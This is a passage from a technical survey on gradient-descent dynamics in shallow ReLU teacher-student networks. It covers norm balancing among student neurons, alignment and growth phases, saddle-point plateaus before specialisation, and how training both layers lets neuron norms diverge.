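The bound θ ≤ constant × Z could fail if the perpendicular parts of all the students were nearly identical. If the students start as exact copies, they remain copies, Z stays at zero and the loss falls exponentially. The same happens if they all start exactly along v. Gaussian initial weights avoid both cases with probability 1. Xu and Du also had to show that the students do not drift towards the first case during training. They found that whenever the largest angle between any two perpendicular parts is below 90°, gradient flow widens it.

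Extra students do help early in training. The gap H shrinks as exp(−mt/2) in the growth phase, so ten students close it five times as fast as two. Wang and Abernethy (2020), in *Understanding How Over-Parametrization Leads to Acceleration*, found a similar effect for neurons that square their input instead of applying ReLU. They trained networks of 1, 3 and 10 students on 200 examples in 10 dimensions, and the larger networks left the initial plateau sooner, even when each network used its own best step size. With more students, each needs a smaller projection on the teacher for their combined projection to be large enough.

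The slow finish also depends on the constant step size. Davis, Drusvyatskiy and Jiang (2024), in *Gradient descent with adaptive stepsize converges (nearly) linearly under fourth-order growth*, alternate many short steps with one long step of size L/‖∇L‖². When ‖∇L‖ is of order L^(2/3), the long step is of order L^(−1/3), so it gets longer as the loss falls. The loss rises quadratically if the sum of the students moves away from v, but only cubically if the students spread apart while their sum stays at v. A long step along the directions of cubic growth disturbs the sum, and the short steps bring it back towards v. For two students that start close enough to a solution, the number of steps needed to get within a distance δ of it grows only like (log 1/δ)². Davis and colleagues confirmed the speed-up in an experiment with two students in 100 dimensions.

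### What the theorem guarantees

Xu and Du write in their abstract that gradient descent automatically balances the students. Their theorem places the students' final norms between ‖v‖/(4m) and 4‖v‖/m, so two students can differ by a factor of up to 16, as in the bounds of Zhu and colleagues. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons*, call starting weights "C-balanced" if the largest norm is at most C times the smallest. If we apply the same term to trained students, Xu and Du's are 16-balanced. The equal-growth calculation suggests that the true ratio is much closer to 1 when the initial weights are small, but the theorem does not establish this.

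The theorem requires very small initial weights. It assumes that σ√d is at most of order m⁻⁴²²⁶‖v‖, which for two students is about 10⁻¹²⁷²‖v‖, up to a constant. Most of the exponent comes from the first phase, where the proved rate of alignment is so slow that reaching a tolerance ε requires initial norms of order ε⁵⁰‖v‖/m. Real training does not seem to need such small weights. In experiments with σ = 0.1, a step size of 0.05 and ‖v‖ = 1, Xu and Du saw the slowdown for every network with more than one student, and the measured exponent tended towards −3.

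The theorem averages over all Gaussian inputs, and a finite training set could change the rate. Suppose the students have turned so close to the teacher that they are active on exactly the same training examples as the teacher. Then no example lies in any of the wedges, and the error depends only on Σⱼ wⱼ − v, so gradient flow shrinks the error exponentially. The students would stop turning before they reached the teacher's direction, and the differences between them would stay fixed. *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data* (2025) proves exponential convergence for another kind of finite training set, which has no teacher and whose inputs are nearly uncorrelated because their dimension is of the order of the square of the number of examples.

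Fixing the outgoing weights matters more for balance. If they train too, the equal-growth argument fails, as the previous section showed. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (Wang, 2026) gives an extreme case with one teacher and Gaussian inputs. All the students start with the same direction and the same contribution to the output. If one student's outgoing weight norm is much larger than its incoming weight norm, and the reverse is true of the others, that one student learns the whole teacher and the others' contributions vanish. The loss then falls exponentially, even though the network has more neurons than it needs. The redundant students stay at a fixed angle to the teacher instead of slowly aligning with it, so the t⁻³ bound does not apply to them.

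## Several target neurons: groups of neurons with similar norms

With several teachers, the students have to divide into groups, one for each teacher. Zhu and colleagues extended Xu and Du's three-phase argument to this case, again with Gaussian inputs and every outgoing weight fixed at 1. They state a theorem that each student ends up along one teacher and that students of the same teacher have comparable norms. However, the alignment step of the proof has a gap, because very small students turn towards the average of the teachers, even if each starts closer to one teacher. The main support for similar norms within a group is therefore a simpler argument about students that already share a direction.

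### What the theorem states

The theorem has m students and k teachers, and makes three main assumptions:

- **Head start.** Each student starts at an angle clearly below 90° to one teacher and almost exactly 90° to every other teacher.
- **Similar teachers.** The teachers are orthogonal to each other and have the same norm ‖v‖.
- **Comparable groups.** Each teacher is the closest one for between m/(3k) and 3m/k students.

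Write mₗ for the number of students that start closest to teacher l. If the initial weights and the step size η are small enough, then after an initial period the norm of each of these students stays between

‖v‖/(4mₗ) and 4‖v‖/mₗ.

After T further steps the loss is at most of order k¹²‖v‖²/(ηT)³.

Two students in the same group can therefore differ in norm by a factor of up to 16. The result does not guarantee the same balance across the whole network, because a larger group divides the same teacher norm among more students. One group may be nine times as large as another, which raises the possible factor to 144 for students in different groups.

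Zhu and colleagues call the head start "weak recovery". Random initial weights do not provide it, because in high dimensions a random vector is nearly orthogonal to any fixed direction. A lemma in their appendix proves this for all students and teachers at once. Students with Gaussian initial weights therefore meet the condition on the other teachers but fail the condition on the closest one. In 100 dimensions, a random student has about a one in 20 million chance of starting within 60° of a given teacher.

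The initial weights must also be extremely small. In the alignment phase, the proved bound on sin²(θ/2), where θ is the angle between a student and its teacher, shrinks only like the (8k)-th root of the growth in norm. Reaching a tolerance ε₁ then requires

σ ≤ ε₁^(16k+2)‖v‖/(10,000m√d),

and the later phases need a very small ε₁. For two teachers and four students, the initial norms would have to be below 10⁻²²⁰⁰‖v‖.

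### Small students turn towards the average teacher

While the students are small, they barely affect the error. Under gradient flow, a student w then moves with velocity

Σₗ [(π − θₗ)vₗ + ‖v‖ sin θₗ · w̄]/(2π),

where θₗ is its angle to teacher l and w̄ = w/‖w‖. With one teacher, this always turns the student towards v. With k teachers, the other k − 1 terms can turn it elsewhere, and the new proof has to control them.

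Each of these cross terms changes the cosine between the student and its own teacher by an amount proportional to cos θₗ, so it has no effect while the student is exactly orthogonal to teacher l. Zhu and colleagues bound cos θₗ by its tiny starting value throughout the phase, but their assumption covers only the start. The orthogonality does not last, because at θₗ = 90° teacher l still adds vₗ/4 to the student's velocity.

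With two teachers of norm 1, a tiny student that points along v₁ has velocity 0.66v₁ + 0.25v₂, so it immediately starts to turn away from v₁. Small positive neurons move in the direction that increases C(u), which here is the average of the label times ReLU(u · x) over all inputs. C is 0.66 along either teacher but 0.76 along their average direction. For orthogonal teachers of equal norm, the average direction is the only maximum, and it is 45° from each teacher when there are two and 60° when there are four. Smaller initial weights give the students more time to turn before they affect the error, so they lose more of their initial alignment with a single teacher.

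This happens because ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2 has a linear part, z/2. The labels therefore contain the linear function ½(Σₗ vₗ) · x, and a small student neuron can reduce the error most by pointing along the sum of the teacher vectors vₗ.

With one teacher there are no cross terms, so this problem does not affect Xu and Du's proof. With several teachers, the final bounds on the norms might still be true, but they would need a different proof, in which the students first grow enough to change the error and then separate. Li and colleagues study this sequence for two students, without assuming a head start.

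### How the groups grow

Suppose that the students have somehow reached their own teachers' directions. Let Hₗ be the gap that group l still has to close, which is ‖v‖ minus the sum of the norms in the group. In one step, each student in group l grows by

η(½Hₗ + (1/2π) Σⱼ Hⱼ), where the sum runs over the other teachers.

The gaps of the other teachers matter because a student of one teacher is active on half of the inputs that activate another. By growing, it also removes part of the error that the other teacher's group has left. Adding up the growth within each group gives a recurrence for the vector of gaps:

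H(t+1) = A H(t) + Q(t), with A = I − (η/2π) M(J + (π − 1)I).

Here I is the identity matrix, M is the diagonal matrix of the group sizes, and J is the all-ones matrix. Q contains the errors from imperfect alignment.

If every group has n students, A has the eigenvalue 1 − ηn(k + π − 1)/(2π) for the average gap. For differences between the teachers' gaps, the eigenvalue is 1 − ηn(π − 1)/(2π), which occurs k − 1 times. With four teachers, the average gap shrinks at a rate of 0.98n and the differences at 0.34n, if time is measured as η times the number of steps. Training therefore closes the average gap almost three times as fast as it evens out the differences.

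A gap can turn negative during the phase, although Zhu and colleagues use the eigenvalues for the largest allowed group size to argue that every gap stays positive. If the gaps differ at all, their differences decay more slowly than their average, so one gap eventually turns negative. For example, let two groups have 4 and 12 students, and let both gaps start at ‖v‖. Without the error term Q, the larger group closes its gap first, overshoots by about 10% of ‖v‖, and then shrinks back as the smaller group catches up. The students would not stay aligned either, because an open gap Hⱼ pulls the students of every other teacher towards vⱼ at the rate Hⱼ/4.

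The argument for similar norms still holds despite both problems. As with one teacher, the differences between the norms of students that share a direction stay constant, regardless of what the other groups do or the sign of their own gap. If the students come to share the direction while still small, they end up with nearly equal norms. The head start was meant to ensure this. If they grow in a common direction and then separate, their final norms also depend on how they separate.

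The last phase closely follows the proof for one teacher. Zhu and colleagues show that the gradient is at least of order L^(2/3)/(k²‖v‖^(1/3)), which gives the T⁻³ rate. This phase starts from a low loss and norms within a factor of 3 of ‖v‖/mₗ, so it does not depend on how training reached that point.

### Does training minimise the norm?

Zhu and colleagues describe their result as an implicit bias towards a minimum "balanced" ℓ2 norm, where the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of squared weights. When the teachers are orthogonal and all outgoing weights are 1, every exact fit divides each teacher among students that point along it. The norms of the students that share a teacher v sum to ‖v‖, so the sum of their squares is smallest when the norms are equal.

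The table compares two ways for four students to divide a teacher of norm 1. The last column is for networks in which both layers can vary and each neuron's incoming norm equals its outgoing norm.

| Each student's share of the teacher | Sum of squared incoming norms, outgoing weights fixed at 1 | Sum of squares over both layers, each neuron balanced |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 2 |
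| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.52 | 2 |

The theorem's bounds allow both divisions, although the second has more than twice the smallest possible sum of squares. For a group of any size, the bounds guarantee only that the sum is at most 3.25 times its minimum. The proof shows that during growth, the students' projections on their teacher stay within a factor of 2 of each other. If the final norms were that close, the sum would be at most 1.125 times the minimum.

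Equal growth from small weights brings the sum of squared norms much closer to its minimum than either bound. The four students in the previous section that ended with norms between 0.235 and 0.265 have a sum of squares of 0.2505. This happens because they start small, and training does not otherwise favour a smaller sum. The pair in that section that started larger and ended at 0.25 and 0.75 has a sum of squares of 0.625, although 0.5 was possible.

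Equal norms within each group would not always minimise the norm of the whole network, because the group sizes also matter. With 16 students and two teachers of norm 1, groups of 8 and 8 give a total squared norm of 0.25, while groups of 4 and 12 give 0.33. In the theorem, the starting angles determine the groups, and students do not move from a large group to a small one.

The claim also depends on fixing the outgoing weights. If both layers can vary and each neuron is balanced, a student that supplies a share c of the teacher has incoming and outgoing weights with squared norm c each. It adds 2c to the total squared norm, and the shares add up to the whole teacher, so the total is the same however the teacher is divided. A preference for small weights then gives no reason for students of the same teacher to have equal norms.

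### The simulations

Zhu and colleagues trained networks with 100 inputs and teachers of norm 5 on 5,000 batches of 512 examples. They used 20 students for two teachers, and 12, 20 or 40 students for four teachers. In all four cases the students turned towards the teachers and grew until their norms levelled off, after which the loss continued to fall. Adding teachers slowed every phase, while adding students shortened the first two phases but had little effect on the final rate of convergence. The boundary between alignment and growth was not very clear.

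These runs do not test the theorem's account of alignment. With σ = 10⁻⁶, a student starts with a norm of about 10⁻⁵, but with four teachers and a step size of 0.0005, the first step moves it by about 0.002, which would leave little of any head start. The runs do suggest that small students can find separate teachers without a head start.

In further runs with four teachers and 20 students, Zhu and colleagues varied σ from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴. Larger initial weights shortened the early phases but made the norms less balanced and the final convergence slower. At σ = 10⁻⁴ the starting norms are about 0.001, while the final norms average about 1, so differences between the starting norms are too small to explain the imbalance directly. The imbalance may arise while the students separate. The paper gives no number for how equal the norms within a group became in any of the runs.

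### What is known without the head start

Students must specialise, however they were initialised, if training nearly eliminates the gradient on every example. Tian (2019), in *Student Specialization in Deep Rectified Networks With Finite Width and Input Dimension*, proved this for networks with more students than teachers. Suppose the inputs fill a region around the origin, no two teachers are parallel, and the gradient is zero at every input. Then each teacher has at least one student with exactly the same direction, provided that some student is active at inputs where the teacher switches on or off and that this student's outgoing weights are not orthogonal to the teacher's.

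The proof uses the linear independence of ReLU neurons with different activation boundaries. A student's gradient is a weighted sum of teacher and student outputs. If it is zero, the weights along each boundary must cancel, so at least one student must share each teacher's boundary. Students that match no teacher contribute nothing to the output if enough other students are active on their boundaries. Tian also proved an approximate version for finitely many examples and small gradients, which covers the lowest layer of deeper networks. These results do not require Gaussian inputs.

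The cancellation fixes only the combined contribution of the students on a boundary, so students can specialise in this sense however the norms are divided. The result also does not show that training will reach such a small gradient. When Tian trained networks on 20 teachers, those with exactly 20 students got stuck despite long training, while wider ones matched more of the teachers.

Zhou and Ge (2024), in *How does Gradient Descent Learn Features*, do prove that a training procedure recovers the teachers, and their teachers need not be orthogonal. The teachers must be separated by some minimum angle, and their outgoing weights can be positive or negative. The main further condition is that they span a space of much lower dimension than the inputs, in which a certain weighted sum of their directions is non-degenerate. The inputs are again Gaussian. Training has three stages:

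1. One gradient step moves the students into the space that the teachers span, where a wide enough network has at least one student near each teacher.
2. With the students' directions fixed, a convex optimisation finds outgoing weights that give a low loss. The procedure then rescales every neuron so that |a| = ‖w‖.
3. Gradient descent trains both layers with weight decay, halving the strength λ of the decay after each round.

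The result for the last stage is local, so it applies only once the loss is close to its minimum. In this stage, weight decay discourages pairs of students whose outputs cancel, because shrinking both reduces the penalty without changing the output. When each neuron is balanced, weight decay also acts as a penalty on the sum of |a|‖w‖ over all students, which favours solutions with few directions. If δ is a student's angle to the closest teacher and ζ is the excess of the regularised loss over its minimum, Zhou and Ge show that the sum of |a|‖w‖δ² is at most of order ζ/λ. Students far from every teacher must therefore be small. As the error goes to zero, each student either aligns exactly with a teacher or shrinks to zero.

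The calculation in the table shows that this penalty does not favour an equal division among the students of one teacher. Zhou and Ge therefore obtain specialisation and balance within each neuron, but not balance between neurons.

Zhou and Ge also subtract the average and the best linear fit from the labels before training, which removes the pull towards the average teacher. For two orthogonal teachers of norm 1, C becomes 0.091 along each teacher and 0.084 along their average, so the best direction for a small student is now that of a single teacher. They replace the middle of training with a convex problem because no proof covers ordinary training of both layers between the early and final stages.

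When students start at about the same size as the teachers, ordinary gradient descent often fails to reach a low loss. Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, integrated the gradient flow equations for 17 orthogonal teachers from 10,000 random starts, with all outgoing weights fixed at 1. With 17 students, 13% of the runs reached an exact fit. With one extra student, about 60% did. With two extra, the paper reports 99.6% in one comparison and 77.5% in another.

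The failed runs ended in local minima where some students point partly away from the teachers they should match, and the others adjust to compensate. Adding one student removed the minima with a single misdirected student, but not those with two or more. The theorem of Zhu and colleagues allows the numbers of teachers and students to be equal. For it to hold in that case, the head start would have to keep training away from all these minima.

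*Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (Ren, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) proves that SGD from a small random start recovers every teacher when the teachers are orthogonal and have very unequal strengths. This takes only a logarithmic factor more students than teachers, and the time to recover each teacher depends on its strength and on how close the nearest student started. The paper replaces ReLU with even activation functions, which have the same value at z and −z and so have no linear part to pull the students together. It also requires that they have no quadratic part. Each student has a single weight vector, whose direction determines the neuron's response to an input and whose squared length multiplies that response. A ReLU neuron with equal incoming and outgoing norms has the same form. One student grows to match each teacher and all the others stay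 close to zero, so the students do not form groups of similar norms.

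## From a shared direction to separate ones: two neurons and a saddle point

When there are several teachers, small students first turn towards the teachers' average, so they have to separate later to match each one. Training often stalls on a plateau before they separate. Saad and Solla described this plateau in *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks* (1995) for three students and three orthogonal teachers of norm 1. Their neurons used the error function, a smooth S-shaped curve, instead of ReLU. All outgoing weights were 1, and training used each random example only once.

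The students soon had nearly the same inner product with every teacher, and the error stopped falling. In the limit of small steps, the theory predicts that all three students reach the same point, (v₁ + v₂ + v₃)/√15, with a norm of 0.45. This point is a saddle. If each student moves slightly towards a different teacher and away from the others, the differences between the students grow exponentially, but at first these differences hardly change the error. The error falls again only once they are large, and each student then specialises in one teacher. Smaller steps or more symmetric starting weights lengthen the plateau.

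Li and colleagues analyse this sequence in the smallest ReLU network that shows it. Two student neurons learn two teacher neurons of norm 1, which are at an angle α of at most 90° to each other. The inputs are Gaussian, the outgoing weights are 1, and training follows gradient flow. The network is not overparameterised, because it has as many students as teachers. Unlike Zhu and colleagues, Li and colleagues do not assume a head start that lets them skip this stage.

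### Why the students learn the average first

Two perpendicular directions matter, the bisector of the teachers, along v₁ + v₂, and the difference direction, along v₁ − v₂. Let z₁ and z₂ be the components of an input along them. With c = cos(α/2) and s = sin(α/2), the labels are

f*(x) = ReLU(cz₁ + sz₂) + ReLU(cz₁ − sz₂).

Changing the sign of z₂ only swaps the two terms, so the labels contain no term proportional to z₂, although they contain one proportional to z₁.

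We can make this precise with Hermite polynomials, which begin z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z. They are uncorrelated when z is a standard normal variable, so any reasonable function of Gaussian inputs splits into parts of order one, two, three and so on. The bisector appears in the labels at order one, and the difference direction first appears at order two, through z₂² − 1.

The order determines how strongly a direction attracts a student at the start. Suppose a student's unit direction has a small component ω along some target direction. A term of order p in that direction adds an amount proportional to ω^p to the student's correlation with the labels, so its pull is proportional to ω^(p−1). If the student's direction is random in d dimensions, ω is about 1/√d. The pull towards the bisector (p = 1) therefore starts at full strength, while the pull along the difference direction (p = 2) starts about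 √d times weaker and grows only as the student turns that way.

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, turned this idea into a general measure called the leap. It is the largest total order in new directions that any single term of the target function introduces, when the terms are arranged to introduce new directions as gradually as possible. They conjecture that SGD with fresh examples needs about d^max(k−1, 1) steps to learn a function of leap k, up to logarithmic factors, and they prove a version for smooth activations and layer-by-layer training. In one experiment, a 300-neuron network learning a sum of four products of inputs in 100 dimensions picked up the products one after another, with a plateau before each drop in the error.

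The two-teacher function has leap 2. By this rule, functions of leap 1 and leap 2 both need about d steps, so learning the second-order direction should take longer by only a logarithmic factor. Li and colleagues also point out that the leap is 2 only because the teachers contribute equally. If their outgoing weights differ, the labels contain a first-order term in z₂.

### Where the gradient vanishes

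Li and colleagues find every stationary point at which both students are nonzero. The table lists these points, with the norms and losses that their formulas give for teachers at 90°. For comparison, a network with zero weights has a loss of 0.659.

| Position of the students | Norms at 90° | Loss at 90° |
|---|---|---|
| One on each teacher | 1 and 1 | 0 |
| Both along the bisector | any two that sum to 1.51 | 0.089 |
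| Both opposite to the bisector | any two that sum to 0.097 | 0.657 |
| One along the bisector, one opposite | 1.51 and 0.097 | 0.086 |
| Outside the teacher plane, 29° on either side of the bisector | 0.85 and 0.85 | 0.074 |

The first row is the global minimum, with the students in either order, and all the others are saddles. The last kind exists only with at least three input dimensions, because the students lean away from the bisector in a direction perpendicular to both teachers.

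The proof first reduces the problem to three dimensions, however many inputs the network has. The velocity of each student is a combination of v₁, v₂, w₁ and w₂, and at a stationary point it is zero. The two teacher terms lie in the teacher plane, so the parts of w₁ and w₂ outside this plane must cancel each other, which is possible only if they are parallel or zero. Both students therefore lie in the space spanned by the teacher plane and one further direction.

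If a student lies outside the plane, neither student can have a component along the difference direction. The stationarity equations require the teachers to pull both students in a common direction p. Within the teacher plane, p always points closer to the bisector than either student does. But the equations also make w₂ a positive multiple of p minus a positive multiple of w₁. If w₁ leans further from the bisector than p, then w₂ leans less far than p, when it should lean further. Both students therefore lie in a plane through the bisector and the extra direction. There they are mirror images of each other, and their angle to the bisector solves an equation with exactly one solution.

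Every stationary point in the list is either a global minimum or a saddle, so the loss has no bad local minima with both students nonzero. For angles up to 90°, this settles a conjecture from Tian's earlier paper, *An Analytical Formula of Population Gradient for two-layered ReLU network* (2017). Tian had shown that a symmetric start gets stuck at a saddle and that a particular tiny perturbation leads to the teachers instead.

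### Turning and growing together

While the students are small, each turns towards the direction whose ReLU output correlates best with the labels. Li and colleagues prove that for any number of teachers with equal norms and equal pairwise angles of at most 90°, the average direction is the unique best one. For two teachers, it remains the unique best direction up to an angle of about 127.5°, beyond which it is not a local optimum.

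Once both students point along the bisector, their norms r₁ and r₂ satisfy

dr₁/dt = dr₂/dt = r_s − (r₁ + r₂)/2,

where r_s = [(π − α/2) cos(α/2) + sin(α/2)]/π. These are the equations for two aligned students of a single teacher with norm 2r_s, so the total norm approaches 2r_s and the difference between the norms stays fixed. At 90°, r_s is 0.755 and the total approaches 1.51. Students that start at 0.01 and 0.02 approach 0.750 and 0.760.

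The pair therefore comes close to the symmetric saddle, where both students equal r_s times the unit bisector. Li and colleagues prove that, for sufficiently small Gaussian starting weights, this happens within a fixed time, except with a probability that shrinks exponentially as d grows. The theorem requires the starting norms to be within some constant factor of each other. This factor can be large, but the weights may then have to start smaller.

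### Splitting at the saddle

Near the symmetric saddle, the Hessian determines which small changes grow. A change that grows at rate μ = 2 sin(α/2)/(πr_s) is multiplied by e^(μt) after time t.

| Small change to the pair | Growth rate | At 90° |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite shifts along the difference direction | μ | 0.60 |
| Opposite shifts out of the teacher plane | μ/2 | 0.30 |
| Norm moves from one student to the other | 0 | 0 |
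| Equal shifts along the difference direction | μ − 1 | −0.40 |
| Equal shifts out of the teacher plane | μ/2 − 1 | −0.70 |
| Equal growth along the bisector | −1 | −1 |

Splitting along the difference direction is the most unstable change. On inputs perpendicular to the bisector, where z₁ = 0, both students output zero but the label is s|z₂|. Shifting the students by +q and −q along some direction adds output near these inputs, in proportion to q² times the square of the input's component in that direction. The gain is largest if the added output falls where the labels are large. For a shift along the difference direction, the gain is proportional to the average of z₂²|z₂|. For a shift out of the plane, the input's component is independent of z₂, so the gain is proportional to the average of |z₂|, which is half as large.

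Teachers that are closer together take longer to separate. The rate μ falls from 0.60 at 90° to 0.36 at 60° and 0.17 at 30°.

Although the difference direction is the most unstable, a pair can leave the teachers' plane first. In *On-line learning dynamics of ReLU neural networks using statistical physics techniques* (Straat and Biehl, 2019), two students stalled while learning two orthogonal teachers. At the plateau, each student had an inner product of about 0.52 with each teacher, and the change that made them specialise grew at a rate of 0.24. Li and colleagues' formulas give 0.525 and 0.239 for the saddle outside the teachers' plane, compared with 0.534 and 0.596 for the symmetric saddle on the bisector. So the students were probably about 58° apart during the plateau, rather than collapsed onto one direction.

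The reason is their starting weights, which had norms of 0.45 and 0.55 and were at right angles to each other and almost at right angles to the teacher plane. Their separation was therefore hundreds of times larger outside the plane than inside it, and the faster growth inside the plane could not make up for this in time.

### How long the escape takes

Let r be the average starting norm, and let a be the initial difference between the students' components along the difference direction. Li and colleagues prove, under further conditions on the start, that the students reach a small fixed distance from the bisector at a time

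T = (1/μ) log(r^μ/a),

up to an error that stays bounded as the starting weights shrink or the dimension grows.

The factor 1/μ comes from exponential growth at the saddle. The factor r^μ appears because the split already grows on the way there. When both students have norm R, the split grows at a relative rate of 2 sin(α/2)/(πR), or μr_s/R, while R increases at a rate close to r_s. The split therefore grows in proportion to R^μ, and by the time the students reach the saddle, it has increased by a factor of about r^(−μ). Since μ is below 1, the split grows proportionally more slowly than the norms, so the angle between the students shrinks even as they move apart.

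In high dimensions, a random start has a split of about r/√d. With teachers at 90° and r = 0.0001, the formula gives a time of 10.1 for d = 100 and 14.0 for d = 10,000, not counting the bounded error. Making the starting weights ten times smaller at fixed d adds about 1.6 to the time.

If the standard deviation σ of the starting weights is fixed instead, r grows like σ√d and a stays near σ. The formula then becomes

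T = (1/μ − 1) log(1/σ) + ½ log d,

again up to a bounded error. The slope of ½ in log d is the same for every angle between the teachers. In experiments with σ = 0.0001 and five random starts per setting, Li and colleagues measured slopes of about 0.48 to 0.55. The further time that the students needed to get close to the teachers hardly depended on d. The dimension therefore delays the splitting but not the final approach.

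The time bound requires stronger assumptions about the initialisation than convergence does. Under gradient flow, the students eventually converge to the two teachers from almost every initialisation, whatever its size. The exceptions have zero probability under random initialisation, and they include two identical students, which can never separate. The convergence theorem gives no time limit, and students that start very close to an exception could stay on the plateau for arbitrarily long.

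The formula for T requires starting norms within a constant factor of each other and a split that is not unusually small. Both students must also start with positive components along the bisector and on opposite sides of it along the difference direction. Only one random start in eight meets these two sign conditions. The product r√d must also be small. The separation outside the plane grows to order √(r√d) by the time the split in the plane reaches a fixed size, so a larger start could bring the students near the out-of-plane saddles. The experiments used random starts without imposing the sign conditions, which suggests that the logarithmic delay is more general than the theorem, but no proof yet covers most random starts.

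### More neurons and other data

Unlike the two-neuron case, larger networks can have bad local minima, as Huang and colleagues found with 17 students and 17 teachers. The plateau also occurs in other networks. In deep networks with smooth activations and a single output, several teacher features first grow as one joint signal, according to *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026). *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks* (2026) finds a symmetric plateau in convolutional students larger than their teacher, again with an escape time of order log d.

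The delay can be much longer when the number of neurons grows with the dimension. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (Zhou, Barbier and Goldt, 2026) studies k students and k random teachers with d proportional to k. The students learn the first-order part of the labels, then the second-order part, and specialise only afterwards. Matching these two parts fixes the sum of the students and the matrix Σᵢ wᵢwᵢᵀ. With two linearly independent teachers, the students must then equal the teachers, in either order. With three or more, a continuous family of solutions that mix the teachers also matches both parts, so only the higher-order parts can distinguish the teachers from these mixtures.

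For ReLU, the next order present is the fourth, and the estimated number of steps to specialise at a fixed learning rate scales as k³/log k. Simulations of networks with up to 560 neurons followed the corresponding formulas for four polynomial activations, whose next orders ranged from three to six.

With a finite training set, specialisation also requires enough examples. Oostwal, Straat and Biehl (2019), in *Hidden Unit Specialization in Layered Neural Networks*, calculate that students specialise only above a critical number of examples. In ReLU networks of any width, specialisation begins gradually. In networks with more than three sigmoidal neurons, it begins abruptly, and unspecialised states can persist even with very large training sets.

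Clear plateaus are nevertheless rare in practice. *Data-Dependence of Plateau Phenomenon in Learning with Neural Network* (2020) attributes this partly to the inputs. The theory usually assumes that inputs vary equally in every direction, but plateaus become hard to see when the variances are small and differ widely between directions.

### What the split does to the norms

Suppose two students start almost exactly along the bisector of two orthogonal teachers, each of norm 1, and the students have norms of 0.3 and 0.9. Because the difference between their norms stays fixed, they approach a saddle with norms of 0.46 and 1.06. Once they specialise, both norms become 1 because each student matches a different teacher. If the teachers had norms of 1 and 5, the students would also need norms of 1 and 5 for an exact fit, even if their norms had been equal on the plateau.

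The two students also separate most slowly when they divide the total norm equally. The Hessian gives a fastest growth rate of 0.60 at the symmetric saddle and 0.78 at the saddle with norms 0.46 and 1.06. The smaller student turns more easily, so an unequal pair separates sooner from the same small displacement.

Students can divide a teacher's norm in different ways only if there are more students than teachers. Straat and Biehl also trained three students on two orthogonal teachers. One student matched the first teacher, and the other two shared the second, ending with norms of about 0.49 and 0.52. This nearly even division arose without a head start, but the two students had also started with similar norms, 0.55 and 0.50. If they had shared a direction throughout, the difference between their norms would have stayed constant, but the one that started larger ended smaller. With error-function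 neurons, one of the two students shrank to zero instead, because two such neurons with smaller weights do not add up to one with larger weights.

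## Unequal norms when both layers are trained

The theorems in which students of the same teacher end up with similar norms all fix the outgoing weights at 1. When both layers train, the norms can end up far apart. Suppose two ReLU neurons point in the same direction, start with norms 0.01 and 0.02, and must together output 1 for a unit-length input along that direction. If only the incoming weights train and the outgoing weights stay at 1, both norms grow by the same amount and end at 0.495 and 0.505. If both layers train and each neuron starts with a = ‖w‖, each norm grows in proportion to its size. The larger norm therefore stays twice the smaller, and they end at 0.447 and 0.894. Each neuron's contribution to the output is a‖w‖ = ‖w‖², so the two neurons contribute 0.2 and 0.8.

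Within-neuron balance therefore preserves inequality in norm between neurons that share a direction. But random incoming weight vectors in high dimensions have nearly equal norms, so if all neurons start balanced, their norms differ little at first and any large differences have to arise during training.

### A race between neurons

In *It's not a Lottery, it's a Race*, Pinson (2026) traces these differences to the neurons' starting directions. The networks are classifiers with one hidden ReLU layer and two outputs, one per class, trained on the cross-entropy loss from small weights. In the first stage, which Pinson calls alignment, the network gives both classes a probability of about ½, so the error is about the same size for every example. Each neuron's outgoing weights turn until the neuron raises the output for the class that activates it more strongly and lowers the other output by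 the same amount. Its incoming weights turn towards the sum of that class's inputs minus the sum of the other's, counting only the examples that activate the neuron.

In the next stage, "unlocking", neurons near their target direction begin to grow. Let p be the product of a neuron's incoming and outgoing norms, G the pull of the data on it, and θ the angle between its incoming weights and G. The relative growth rate of p is proportional to ‖G‖ cos θ. If G and θ stay constant, p grows exponentially at a rate proportional to cos θ, so small differences in alignment between neurons become large differences in p.

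The last stage, "racing", makes the advantage permanent. The neurons that grow first fit the examples they share with the rest of their group. This reduces the errors, which shrinks the gradients for the slower neurons, so they stop growing while still small.

The exponential formula probably overstates the effect of the starting angle, because it treats θ as constant. A balanced neuron under a constant pull turns about as fast as it grows, and its final norm is proportional to 1 + cos θ₀, where θ₀ is the starting angle. Take two neurons of equal starting size with cos θ₀ = 0.9 and 0.8. If their angles stayed fixed, the first would contribute 4.6 times as much as the second once the first's contribution had grown a millionfold. If the neurons turn towards the pull, this ratio never exceeds 1.11.

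Differences in the strength of the pull have no such limit. Neurons that are active on different examples can have different G, and a neuron with a 10% stronger pull keeps a 10% higher exponential growth rate until the errors shrink. If two such neurons start with contributions of 10⁻⁸, the weaker one is at 0.19 when the stronger reaches 1, compared with 0.035 if they start at 10⁻¹⁶. Smaller starting weights therefore make these neurons less equal, whereas they make aligned neurons more equal when the outgoing weights are fixed.

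Pinson tested the account on grayscale CIFAR-10 images, with aeroplanes and cats as one class and cars and birds as the other. Each network had 250 hidden neurons.

| Training images | Standard deviation of starting weights | Merging aligned neurons after training | Exponential growth with cos θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | below 0.01 | leaves 150 neurons and raises the loss by 0.1% | very clear just before the loss falls |
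| 200 | 0.01 | changes the loss noticeably | present but less clear |
| 2,000 | 0.01 | changes the loss noticeably | weakest |

In all three settings, neurons that were better aligned early in training tended to end up larger. With the smallest starting weights, the pattern was already visible at initialisation and was strong by step 500, before the loss fell. However, the plots pool neurons with different pulls, so they cannot separate the effect of the angle from that of the pull. The last network has 1,024 inputs and 250 neurons, which gives it over 250,000 weights for 2,000 images, although Pinson calls it underparameterised.

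### Merging, pruning and lottery tickets

Neurons that share a direction can be merged into one neuron with their combined contribution, whether or not they contribute equally. But pruning, which deletes small neurons or weights, works well only if the sizes are unequal. For example, four aligned neurons that each supply a quarter of the output can be merged into one, but deleting any of them removes a quarter of the output.

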